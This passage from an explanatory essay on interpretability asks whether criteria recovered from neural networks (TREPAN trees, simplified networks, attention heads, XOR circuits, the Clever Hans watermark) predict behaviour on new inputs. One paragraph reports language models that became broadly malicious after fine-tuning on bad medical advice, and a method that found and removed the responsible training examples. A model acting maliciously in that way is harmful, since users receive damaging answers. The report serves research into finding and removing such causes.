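| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

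The grandmasters evidently learned something from the examples, but perhaps not the individual concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions might simply have encouraged them to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, although they think players at this level would be less susceptible to this. The grandmasters had no comparison group, although the student program was compared with one trained on random positions. Testing each grandmaster on concepts they had not studied would have helped to separate the two explanations.

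The researchers couldn't fully describe the concepts either. They characterised one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In one example of another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn advance weakens the black king's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. A second example of the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a related difficulty in another strong chess network, where they could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but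 only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

### What the list leaves out

A list of similar training cases doesn't show which features make them similar, and the learner's label can depend on those features. Two learners that have stored AX, AW and BW may label BX differently because one uses both features and the other uses only the first. Listing the three stored cases would give the same explanation for both learners.

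A contrastive question can specify the respect in which training examples are relevant to a decision. Sindlinger and colleagues asked which training sentences favoured "himself" over "herself", rather than which ones made the whole sentence likely. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant examples. The contrastive question requires a suitable alternative, though, and outside such experiments a user may not know which one to choose.

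Kowal and colleagues specify the respect in which examples count as similar by choosing a direction in the network's activations. They tested this on models that had become generally malicious after training on material such as bad medical advice. They ranked the training examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and trained the model again. The new model gave less malicious answers, so the removed examples had caused the behaviour. The method also outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. But the researchers chose the direction, and examples that are similar in the respect they chose may not be similar in the respect that decided a particular answer.

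PRISM's prototypes come from the model's own training, and each has both nearby passages and a list of favoured tokens. Together, these sometimes make it obvious in what respect the passages are similar. One prototype is active in passages that end in "San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Another favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", and a language model labelled it "psychological concepts". But the passages shown for it all end in "a sense of", so "words that follow 'a sense of'" would fit just as well. The two labels lead to different predictions for a passage about belonging that doesn't use that phrase, so running the model on such a passage would show which label is better.

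## Do recovered criteria predict what a model does in new cases?

Kuhn warned that rules reconstructed from past practice may fail on the next case. Researchers can test for this in a neural network by comparing its answers on new cases with those predicted by the recovered criterion, which may be a feature label, a circuit or a written rule.

### Fitting a tree to a network

One of the older ways to recover criteria ignores the network's internals. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a program that describes a network by a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case's features, in which each answer leads to another question or to a label. TREPAN has the network label the training cases, then searches for questions that separate the cases by those labels. It always extends the tree at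 the point with the highest value of

share of all cases that reach the point × (1 − fidelity at the point)

Fidelity is the share of cases that the tree and the network label the same way, so the tree grows where the two disagree most. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. If the training data don't supply enough, it creates more by picking each feature's value at random, roughly as often as that value occurs in the training data, and has the network label them.

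Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
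| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Even perfect fidelity wouldn't show that a system uses a rule. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored case. Fidelity tests only conformity, the weakest of Davies's grades. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this agreement in outputs external fidelity, to distinguish it from a match between the two decision processes.

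Fidelity also depends on which cases the researcher checks. Two trees can both agree with a network that AX and AW are stars and BW is a circle, and still disagree about BX. TREPAN partly guards against this because it picks each feature's value independently. It would sometimes combine B with X and find out how the network classifies BX, which the network's answers to the other three cases can't show. But it wouldn't try values far outside the training data, and Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity only on ordinary test cases.

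Explanations can match a model much less closely in unusual cases. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear formula imitated a network that predicted Californian house prices, but its accuracy in doing so fell sharply for the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) found that several common kinds of explanation lost fidelity when the statistics of the data changed, while a method built to withstand such changes lost less than 10%.

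### Simplified networks

Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because researchers often simplify its activations before they interpret them. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that sorted a network's activations into a few states and described the network as a machine that moves between them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original in new cases.

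Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 kinds of bracket. They then compressed the activations that determine which earlier bracket the network attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. They suggest that the simplified network kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the original needed.

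A different simplification had the opposite effect. When the network was made to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than the training data. A researcher who studied only the simplified networks could have expected too little or too much of the original, depending on the method. Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, though not on more deeply nested Java.

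### Counting or nesting?

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that two rules explain equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

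| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | New cases only |

The transformers differed in their number of layers (one, two or three), their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the strength of weight decay (the penalty on large weights). All of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On 1,000 new strings like the last one in the table, 66 transformers accepted them all, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of those had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the new strings. Li and colleagues conclude that networks tend to follow one rule or another rather than a mixture. That fits the one-layer networks well, but most of the 180 deeper ones rejected between 10% and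 90% of the new strings.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of those they should reject. All 18 were trained without weight decay. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting also seemed to go through a first-bracket phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the 18 networks had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. This is an extreme case of what Kuhn feared, because the counting rule fits the networks' past answers almost perfectly but doesn't predict how they classify the new strings.

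### Predicting the rule from attention

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the parts of each layer that separately weight the earlier symbols. A bracket violates the nesting rule if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

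Some of these heads always attended more to the violations. Most, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching heads, did so only if the last bracket was a violation, and otherwise attended to the brackets that weren't violations. A network that only counts doesn't need to track where the violations are, so either kind of head might indicate that a network will follow the nesting rule.

Among the deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, and 68% of those that rejected more than half had such a head. The 96% would be less impressive if most deeper networks rejected more than half anyway, so Li and colleagues also computed the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind (guessing gives 0.5). They tested each method on networks it had not been fitted to.

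| Basis of the prediction | Random selection of networks | Networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| A head that separates violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For a random selection of networks, the number of layers and the weight decay predicted the rule better than attention patterns did, so looking inside the networks was unnecessary. The attention patterns were useful when the settings were unfamiliar and past results were no help. Even then, 0.73 is too low to rely on for predicting what a particular network will do.

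Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For new sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 of the networks, an early head attended particularly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, making up 85% of all the networks that did.

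Those percentages imply that 53 of the 79 networks mostly followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every network would therefore be right 67% of the time, and predicting it only for networks with the head would be right 72% of the time. The head is informative, since only 8 of the 20 networks without it followed the rule, but using it improves the predictions only slightly.

### Heads that work against the rule

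A head can indicate nesting without being part of how the network checks for it. To test whether the heads in the bracket networks were, Li and colleagues forced them all to spread their attention evenly. Networks whose heads had picked out violations in the new strings then rejected fewer of those strings, so that attention had been helping. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to reject the strings, even though they were just as strongly associated with nesting. Altering one head at a time gave the same result, with smaller effects.

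This finding holds when the researchers classify heads by what they do on the new strings. But the predictions used heads classified on familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to picking out violations when the strings are new. Among heads classified on familiar strings, the intervention tended to reduce nesting for both kinds, so the heads used for the predictions may mostly have supported the rule. In the question networks, removing the head's telltale attention changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

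The effects of ablation depended heavily on which strings were tested, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on the method. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to new strings considerably. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed, leaving little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings and fail on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar strings is weak evidence that the ablated part is unimportant.

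### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Interventions can also support too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with all other parts removed.

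They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logical operation. For example, XOR can be "one or the other, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. The researchers also started with two procedures for XOR and looked for places in the network that could implement them. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, and every intervention had the effect that the procedure required.

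When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but every network in the size comparison had more than one interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations, and two circuits may differ by a single unit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so all the explanations give the same answers for every ordinary case. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any of them. The choice matters for a task with unchecked cases, because two circuits that agree on familiar data could give different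 answers on those cases.

The result is harder to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure. Such an explanation may exist, but Méloux and colleagues show that passing the usual tests isn't enough to identify it. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those of the parts the explanation leaves out.

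### The horse in the corner

A recovered criterion sometimes predicts new cases very well. Budding's example of the horse watermark, a tag naming the picture's source, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Budding's account differs from the original case, in which only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark and the image classifier that relied on it was an older kind, not a deep neural network.

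Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that divides a classifier's score for an image among the pixels. For some horse pictures, most of the score came from the lower left corner, where the tag was. The classifier had excellent test results because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags. It no longer labelled those pictures as horses when the researchers cut the tag out, and its label for a picture of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

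The Ferrari is the kind of case that Kuhn's warning calls for, because the tag and the animal had always indicated the same answer before. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the pixel maps of all the horse pictures and found that, besides the tag, the classifier relied on horses with riders and on hurdles and other riding equipment.

Removing the tag from horse pictures hardly affected a deep network trained on the same pictures, but the network had a different shortcut. The researchers had made the pictures square by padding their edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network used this as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the kind of padding strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the pixel maps by eye, and found it only when a program grouped the maps automatically.

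### Cause or prediction?

Researchers disagree about which standard an interpretation should meet. The causal standard requires it to identify the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, while the predictive standard requires it to correctly predict what the network will do with new inputs. The interpretation "tag means horse" meets both standards, but the interpretation based on sign-matching heads meets only the predictive one on the new bracket strings.

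The best argument for the causal standard is that a correlation may disappear when circumstances change. Li and colleagues could connect heads with nesting because they had trained hundreds of similar networks, whereas the user of a large language model usually has just one. If a different training method produced the same heads without the nesting rule, someone relying on the old correlation would not know that it no longer held. A mechanism that the network uses gives a better reason to expect the same behaviour again, provided it is still at work in the new case.

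In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that recovered criteria can predict what a model does in new cases. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. They first used familiar prompts to find the activations that carry the intermediate results. For each new prompt, they copied those activations into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If so, they took it as a sign that the model had answered the new prompt correctly.

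On familiar prompts, this causal method scored 0.91 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while a probe on the prompt's last token scored 0.96. When the researchers changed the currency format, the causal method fell only to 0.86, but the probe fell to 0.63. The causal method did best on eight of ten such tests. But its advantage depends on knowing the mechanism. Some activations in early layers also had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

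The best argument for the predictive standard is that people mostly use a model by giving it new inputs, and rarely by altering its activations. A causal test on familiar data can mislead them in the same way a fidelity score can, as the ablations of the bracket networks show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a faithful explanation requires its steps to match the network's only over a specified range of data. Li and colleagues add that other sciences often rely on correlations. Geneticists have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers, and such a link can be useful before anyone knows its cause.

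Prediction seems the better final test, since a causal account that fails on new inputs has missed something about how the network handles them. But causal evidence is still the best available reason to trust an interpretation on untried inputs. Some researchers already require both. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models that make predictions from tables of data, accepts a rule only if it closely matches the model's answers on held-out cases and still does so after an intervention that preserves only the parts named in the rule. However, held-out cases from the same datasets are unlikely to expose a criterion that appears only when the data change.

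Testing a model on cases where two known rules disagree can still miss a third rule. The 18 first-bracket networks rejected about 55% of the new bracket strings because about 55% of those strings began with a closing bracket. That score alone would have suggested that the networks sometimes followed the counting rule and sometimes the nesting rule. Li and colleagues noticed the third rule because they compared the networks' answers string by string and found that these 18 agreed almost perfectly with one another.
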